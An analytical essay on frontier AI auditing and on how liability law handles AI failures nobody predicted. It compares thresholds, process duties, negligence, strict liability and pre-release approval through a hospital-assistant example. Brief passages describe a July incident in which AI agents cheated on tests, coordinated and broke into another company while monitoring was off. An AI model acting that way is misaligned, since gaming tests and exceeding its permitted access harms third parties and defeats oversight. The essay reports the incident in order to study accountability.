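Auditors with more access to a company are often less independent of it. DeepMind's reviewers were free to criticise, but they worked from published documents and had little contact with the company. A tester who works inside the company sees far more but depends on its goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit justifies. It also examines the risks of having companies pay for their own audits.

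In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include a secure workplace on site, conversations with employees, a procedure for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication. These address weaknesses of developer-paid testing, but OpenAI still chose the assessors. Readers of their reports should check what the assessors asked to see and did not get.

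### What Singapore learned by pairing testers with products

Most organisations that use AI buy a product built on someone else's model, so the tests most relevant to them are tests of the product. In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI. The aim was to learn how to test such products, and the pilot did not certify them.

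The participants found that deciding what to test took a lot of work, because the important risks depended on how the system was used. Hardly anyone had suitable test data ready, so people had to create realistic and difficult cases, often with the help of AI. Testing only the final output was sometimes not enough, and testers learned more when they could also examine the intermediate steps. In the hospital's assistant, for example, a tester who sees which letters the search function selected can tell whether the search or the model omitted the allergy. The participants also concluded that automatic graders were necessary at scale but needed careful design and comparison with human judgment.

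An independent tester therefore cannot judge the system with a standard test alone. The hospital has to explain its work, supply cases and give the tester access to the system. This gives the hospital influence over the result, so the tester should report who chose the risks and the data.

### Accrediting the auditors

Accreditation means that a recognised body checks whether an auditor is competent and impartial. It exists only for audits of management systems, where ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, sets requirements for firms that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. To accredit a laboratory that measures omissions in medical summaries, an accreditation body would have to judge the laboratory's method, and researchers do not yet agree on how to measure these omissions.

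The UK has a large market for such services. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in AI assurance, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, though independent firms made up only a small part of the market. The government planned to bring together a group to write a code of ethics and define the skills assessors need, and to set up an £11 million fund for new methods. That government ended in 2026, and the official website now labels the roadmap as a publication of that government. The roadmap is therefore not a reliable guide to current policy, or evidence that a British AI auditor has passed any official check.

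In the United States, Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed a more ambitious scheme in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026. They object that AI safety claims still rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by testers the companies selected. Under their proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, fund them through industry fees and assign them to developers. This goes further than financial auditing, where an official board oversees the auditors but companies still choose their own.

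An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays auditors affects what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers had environmental auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited reduced pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

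The American proposal has two weak points. Paying the fees would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, yet the clearinghouse would need government oversight. They want Congress to account for this when designing the clearinghouse. In California, OpenAI has supported two bills on the same problem, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

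### Government evaluators

The US government can also test models itself. Under an order from June 2026, developers may let it preview their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished the framework for these tests in August. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that they concern models' ability to hack computers.

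Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government keeps the benchmarks and thresholds classified. Keeping them secret makes it harder for developers to train models for the tests and avoids giving attackers ideas. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House had still not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies being tested knew more about the rules than the public did.

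Political independence is a further concern. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) stated that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating advanced AI, had been told to report informally to a White House office. If the White House wants a model released, outsiders cannot check whether an unpublished test against a secret threshold was fair. The report does not show that anyone altered a result.

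NIST's evaluation programme, which grades models on data that only NIST holds, is more useful to ordinary buyers because it is not limited to hacking. However, Kelley reported that it covers only selected areas. A hospital could use these grades to decide which models to try, but they would not measure how often its own assistant omits a patient's allergy.

### Auditing without a performance standard

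An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first US state law to do so. Like related laws in California and New York, SB 315 relies on safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether the right people reviewed them and whether the records are genuine. But without a legal limit on dangerous behaviour or an agreed way to measure it, the auditor can certify only that the developer followed its own plan.

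Auditing suppliers against their own plans can reward vague plans. Suppose one supplier of hospital assistants promises at most one missing allergy per 1,000 summaries and has two. Another promises only to "review omissions monthly", and does so, but has ten missing allergies per 1,000 summaries. The auditor would have to report a failure by the first supplier and none by the second, although the second supplier's product leaves out five times as many allergies. The first supplier would probably promise less the next year. European conformity assessment has the same weakness wherever providers set their own criteria.

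Such an audit is still worth having because it makes it risky for a developer to announce safeguards it does not use, and it creates records that a court can examine later. After the July incident, for example, an auditor could have established that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the tests, even if people disagreed about what risk of escape was acceptable.

Besides comparing conduct with a plan, Illinois's auditors could give a separate opinion on whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions. Barrett and colleagues had no performance standard either, but they still showed that DeepMind's evidence did not support its claim. The auditors could also publish the failure rates they find and how they measured them. In the example, buyers would then see ten missing allergies against two, and the vague promise would no longer help the second supplier.

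Auditors cannot decide whether two missing allergies per 1,000 summaries are acceptable. The auditors in Gujarat could identify factories that polluted too much because the law had already set a limit and specified how to measure pollution.

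## Setting accountability requirements when prediction is partial

An auditor may find that a hospital's AI assistant omits two drug allergies per 1,000 summaries, but somebody else has to decide whether the supplier should be held responsible for the omissions. Lawmakers decide this in advance, buyers decide it in contracts, and courts decide it after the harm. Each has to deal with a supplier that could foresee some failures but not others.

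Lawmakers have five main options: set a maximum failure rate, prescribe how developers must work, make developers pay for harm only if they were careless, make them pay whether or not they were careless, or require official approval before release. Legal systems usually combine several of these.

### Performance thresholds

Supporters of performance thresholds want a result that an outsider can check. A law might allow at most one missing allergy per 1,000 summaries, specify how to count omissions and let suppliers decide how to meet the limit. The regulator would need to know how often the assistant fails, but not why.

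Such a rule requires a failure rate measured in conditions close to those of use. This is feasible for a limit of one in 1,000, because by the rule of three, 3,000 summaries without an omission would be enough. A limit of one in a million would take three million summaries, and few suppliers could afford to have doctors check that many.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He would rather have competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But someone still has to decide which outcomes count and how to measure them, and those decisions are most of what setting a threshold involves. A legislature can also let a regulator set the threshold and revise it regularly.

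A limit on the error rate does not help the people harmed by the errors it allows. An assistant that writes 500,000 summaries a year can omit 500 allergies and still comply, so the law needs another rule for who pays when one of those patients is hurt.

### Duties of process and Article 9

A developer that cannot promise a result can still control its own practices, so lawmakers can require it to look for risks, reduce them and keep records. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider following the EU's code for general-purpose models must also assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must give the people responsible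 enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Article 9 of the AI Act imposes a duty of this type on providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. Throughout the life of the system, the provider has to:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
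3. evaluate any further risks that show up in monitoring after release;
4. adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step.

The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable and test the system against measures and probability thresholds it set beforehand. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

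The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It doesn't define a reasonably foreseeable risk, so authorities and courts will have to. If the hospital assistant counted as high-risk, a missing allergy would clearly be a known risk, and a doctor giving an English-only assistant a letter in Polish would clearly be foreseeable misuse. A failure that nobody had imagined would fall outside the first step, but the provider couldn't ignore it once monitoring revealed it. Article 9 therefore depends mainly on predicting kinds of failure, with rough estimates of their rates.

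Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023) that AI regulation focuses on familiar, immediate harms and neglects rare catastrophes. A provider could analyse every reasonably foreseeable risk and still be unprepared for the most serious one. Kolt wants regulators to prepare for large-scale harms that have no precedent.

A lawmaker can require some safeguards without naming the failure they protect against. For instance, OpenAI's central control for halting a model's output works whatever the model is doing, and limits on what an agent may access work against failures that nobody has listed. Kolt's objection is therefore a good reason to supplement a list of foreseeable risks with duties to adopt such safeguards.

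### Negligence and what courts mean by foreseeable

Under negligence law, people pay for harm if they failed to take reasonable care and should have foreseen harm of that kind. Supporters like that a careful company owes nothing and that courts can apply the standard to new technology without waiting for legislation.

American judges sometimes judge care with a formula that Learned Hand, a federal judge, proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

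*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the assistant cannot read letters scanned upside down, and therefore omits an allergy from one in every 10,000 summaries. At 500,000 summaries a year, it would make 50 such omissions. If one in 100 leads to a severe reaction that costs €200,000, the expected loss is 50 × 0.01 × €200,000, or €100,000 a year. A program that turns the pages the right way up costs €20,000 a year, so a careful supplier would install it. For a supplier with a tenth of the customers, the expected loss is only €10,000 a year, so leaving the program out would be reasonable. Judging whether a supplier was negligent therefore requires some idea of how often a failure would occur, as well as what kind of failure it is.

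Negligence law does not require anyone to foresee the exact event. In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion severely burned one of them. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that the boy could recover damages because it was foreseeable that a child might be burned by a lamp, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

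A year later, the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner* the other way. A cover had slipped into a vat of molten chemicals at a factory, and a minute or two later an unknown reaction threw the liquid over a worker. The worker lost because the employer could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption.

Both victims suffered burns, and the outcome of each case depended on how broadly the judges described the kind of accident. The same problem arises with AI. The July incident was easy to foresee if it is described as "agents cheat on a test", but apparently nobody foresaw that "agents with separate tasks organise themselves and break into another company". A legislature can reduce the uncertainty by listing the harms for which developers are accountable.

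An American court applied the broader view to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the negligence claim because Garcia had adequately alleged that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk of harm. In Florida, a duty of care can arise from a general risk to others, so Garcia did not have to show that the company could have foreseen what her son would do. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

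In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst argues that negligence law may leave people without a claim against someone who harmed them by relying on AI. A doctor using an AI tool, for example, often cannot tell which outputs are wrong, and nobody can pay close attention to hundreds of mostly correct ones. A court may therefore find that the doctor acted reasonably, and the injured patient's claim against the doctor would fail. Selbst concludes that other rules are needed alongside negligence law, including ones that make AI tools easier to understand.

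One answer is to hold the supplier accountable instead of the doctor. A supplier that sees half a million summaries can expect a fairly stable rate of omissions, even though a doctor cannot foresee an omission for one patient. But to prove that the supplier was careless, the patient needs evidence about its design decisions and tests, most of which only the supplier has.

### Strict liability and the EU's new directive

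Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Its supporters argue that the developer profits from the product, knows most about it and can spread the cost of accidents through prices and insurance. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for unknown failures, because they must pay for every accident that further research could have prevented. Under negligence, a company that already takes the usual precautions gains little from that research.

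The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies this principle to software, including AI. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, a start date that a correction in May moved one day earlier. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

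The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An AI system can therefore make a mistake without being defective, and courts will have to decide how many mistakes people should expect.

The directive makes proof easier for claimants. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation where the damage is "of a kind typically consistent" with it. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect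 or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. As Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) point out, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which may make proof easier still.

The directive protects only natural persons. It covers death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must pay for injuries even when it is not at fault, but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

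Product liability also has a gap for wrong information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper column was not a defective product, although it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, an opinion for the German parliament, Wagner (2026) concludes that dangerously wrong medical advice from a chatbot also remains outside product liability. The hospital assistant is harder to classify. A patient could argue that the software failed to process a record, while the supplier could argue that a summary is only information.

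### The defence for undiscoverable defects

A company escapes liability under the directive if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Proving that its own engineers missed the defect isn't enough. In a 1997 case on the same defence in the old directive, the Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts if it was accessible at the time.

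Under the German government's 2026 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, the relevant date for assessing scientific knowledge is normally the product's release. If the maker keeps control of the product, for instance because it can still supply updates, the relevant date is when that control ends. A supplier that still updates its assistant therefore could not rely on the state of scientific knowledge at launch if researchers have since discovered the defect.

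The defence rarely works. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which a maker used it successfully. One case in that opinion shows why it would seldom help an AI company. A reusable mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child, probably because of a hairline crack that the bottler could not detect. In 1995, Germany's highest civil court refused the bottler the defence because everyone in the industry knew that bottles could have such cracks. Wagner notes that lawyers dispute the court's reasoning but not the result. By the same logic, a supplier that knows its assistant sometimes omits allergies could not defend itself by proving that nobody could have predicted a particular omission.

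Member states may exclude the defence, within limits. In a survey updated in August 2026, Covington (2025) lists nine countries that have kept it: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Finland still excludes it. Hungary limits its use for medicines, according to Lanphear and colleagues. By September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. The Bundestag passed the German reform in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026).

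German law has long denied the defence to makers of approved products containing genetically modified organisms because their risks are especially hard to foresee. Lawmakers treated this unpredictability as a reason for more liability. The directive would allow a country to do the same for AI if the measure covered only specific products and the country showed that it was proportionate and in the public interest. Wagner opposes such exceptions, arguing that the defence has left no significant gaps and that singling out more types of product is hard to justify. If courts follow the bottle case, Wagner is probably right that the defence does little harm, though it would matter for a truly new kind of failure.

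### Objections to strict liability and the withdrawn directive

The German industry federation BDI objects in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026) that the new rules tilt the balance against industry, create uncertainty and invite abusive claims. In the DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), Germany's chambers of commerce fear that opponents will use disclosure to fish for evidence. The directive partly addresses these concerns by limiting disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and by letting courts protect trade secrets. But the uncertainty will remain until courts decide how safe people may expect AI to be.

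In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims who must prove fault by giving them access to evidence and a presumption of causation. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

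Kokalari overlooks that the AI Act mainly regulates conduct and does not itself compensate victims. The Product Liability Directive fills only part of the gap. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses who should answer for harm during testing, before a product reaches the market. The July incident involved such harm. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company, and the directive generally excuses a maker that has neither marketed the product nor put it into service.

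*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes extending strict liability much further. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so the threat of ordinary damages gives it too little reason to be careful. Weil would therefore add punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger, and require developers to carry insurance.

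If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing €1 trillion of harm for which nobody could collect damages, the expected loss is €1 million. If it also has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same type, a court would add €1 million ÷ 0.001, or €1 billion, to the damages for that accident. The developer would then face the full expected cost in advance.

But if the chance of catastrophe is one in 100 million, the added damages should be only €10 million, and no test can show which figure is right. Weil's supporters can reply that adding nothing treats the catastrophe as impossible, which is also a guess. That justifies some extra payment, but a court would have little evidence for any figure it picked. Ordinary strict liability avoids this difficulty because the court measures harm that has already happened.

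### Approval before release and the three US bills

People who favour approval before release worry about harm that compensation cannot repair. They want a regulator to examine the evidence while it can still prevent the harm, as the FDA does for many medical devices. But the regulator has to know which failures to test for and how much risk to accept. If it overlooks a kind of failure, a dangerous system may go on sale with official approval.

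The regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposal, notes that such a requirement is only as effective as the agency's capacity allows. It suggests that, with about five frontier developers to assess, the government might work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

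*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress that combine approval with other duties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version in July. It required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan's revised version relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. It is mostly a set of process duties.
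- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, also with independent verifiers.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Three members of the House first announced this proposal in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and it is now a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

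Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its liability rule could cover failures that nobody foresaw, depending on how Congress words it. The bill would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, which would leave more time to study each model before the next. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

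The timing of approval matters as much as its strictness. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered the July incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to covering it, but even an evaluation before internal use can go wrong if the test environment is not secure.

### One missing allergy under all five rules

Suppose an update leaves the hospital assistant unable to read pages scanned upside down. The only letter that mentions a patient's penicillin allergy was scanned upside down, so the assistant's summary omits the allergy. A hospital doctor signs the summary, the family doctor prescribes a penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. Treatment and lost earnings cost €200,000.

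The legal limit is one omission per 1,000 summaries, and the supplier's regulator-approved plan requires 3,000 test summaries after every update. In one version of this example, the supplier tested all 3,000 summaries and found no omissions, while in the other it tested only 500.

| Rule on its own | The supplier ran 3,000 tests | The supplier ran 500 tests | Evidence that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
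| Performance threshold | The patient bears the loss | The patient bears the loss; the supplier may pay a fine because it cannot show that it met the limit | Number of tests and omissions |
| Duty of process | The patient bears the loss | The patient bears the loss; the supplier may pay a fine | The plan and the test records |
| Negligence | The supplier pays if a careful supplier would have corrected upside-down pages; the hospital may share the cost | The same, unless the patient can prove that the missing tests made the difference | Cost and benefit of the correction; time the doctor had for checking |
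| Strict liability | The supplier pays if the court finds a defect | The supplier pays if the court finds a defect | The letter, the summary and the patient's medical records |
| Approval before release | The patient bears the loss | The patient bears the loss; the regulator may fine the supplier or withdraw approval | The approved plan and the test records |

The skipped tests may give the patient only a weak claim. If the fault affects one summary in 10,000, running all 3,000 tests would have had only a 26% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities could find that the supplier broke its promise but that keeping it would probably not have prevented the injury. The missing page correction is a better basis for a negligence claim.

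Under strict liability, the supplier could argue that an assistant with so few omissions is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. The patient could reply that a cheap correction would have prevented this omission. In the EU, the supplier could not win just by showing that it had met the legal limit, because the directive excuses only defects that result from complying with the law.

Regulatory approval can make it harder for injured people to get compensation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's state-law claims that the device should have been safer. A legislature that introduces approval for AI should therefore state whether injured people can still sue.

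### Whether unpredictability excuses everyone

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known argument that nobody may be responsible for some AI failures. Matthias argues that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict, so it seems unjust to hold either responsible. Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

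Matthias has identified a real problem for blame, but someone may still have to answer for a failure that nobody could predict. Often only the exact event was unpredictable. The bottler could not have known which bottle would explode, and the Post Office could not have expected an explosion, yet both could foresee the kind of injury and take precautions. Similarly, most harmful errors in medical summaries today are of a kind that can be foreseen and guarded against, even if the exact error cannot be predicted.

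Accountability can also mean paying for a harm without admitting guilt. If the supplier doesn't pay for an injury, the patient bears the cost, despite having had even less chance of predicting or preventing the failure. Excusing the supplier requires the further principle that only people at fault should ever pay, which the law has not generally accepted for defective products.

The case for excusing the supplier is stronger when the kind of failure is new. The supplier could not have designed against it, and an insurer may be unable to price it, so liability might only make a useful product more expensive or keep it off the market. But a supplier can foresee that some failures will be of types it has never seen, and it can roughly estimate their share with the Good-Turing estimate. If it still releases the product, it can set money aside for them. The estimate doesn't hold for a new model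 or an inventive attacker, so the amount set aside may be far too low.

It seems fair to make commercial developers compensate people for physical harm from both known and new kinds of failure, and to reserve fines and punitive damages for developers that ignored a foreseeable kind of failure or broke a duty they could have met. This keeps some useful products off the market, but it places the cost of a failure on the party best able to learn from it. Lawmakers can add error thresholds for narrow uses where errors can be measured. Requiring approval makes most sense where a failure could do more harm than any company could pay for.

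None of the five rules requires anyone to predict the particular case, unlike a duty to stop every harmful output:

| Requirement | Kind of failure | Rate of failure | Particular case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | Needed, to know what to count | Needed, in conditions close to use | Not needed |
| Duty of process, such as Article 9 | Needed for known and reasonably foreseeable risks | Rough estimate, to set priorities | Not needed |
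| Negligence | Needed, at least in general terms | Rough estimate, to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost | Not needed |
| Strict liability | Not needed, unless the law allows a defence for undiscoverable defects | Useful for insurance, but not needed to decide who pays | Not needed |
| Approval before release | Needed, to choose the tests | Needed wherever the regulator sets a limit | Not needed |
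| Duty to stop every harmful output | Needed | Not enough | Needed |
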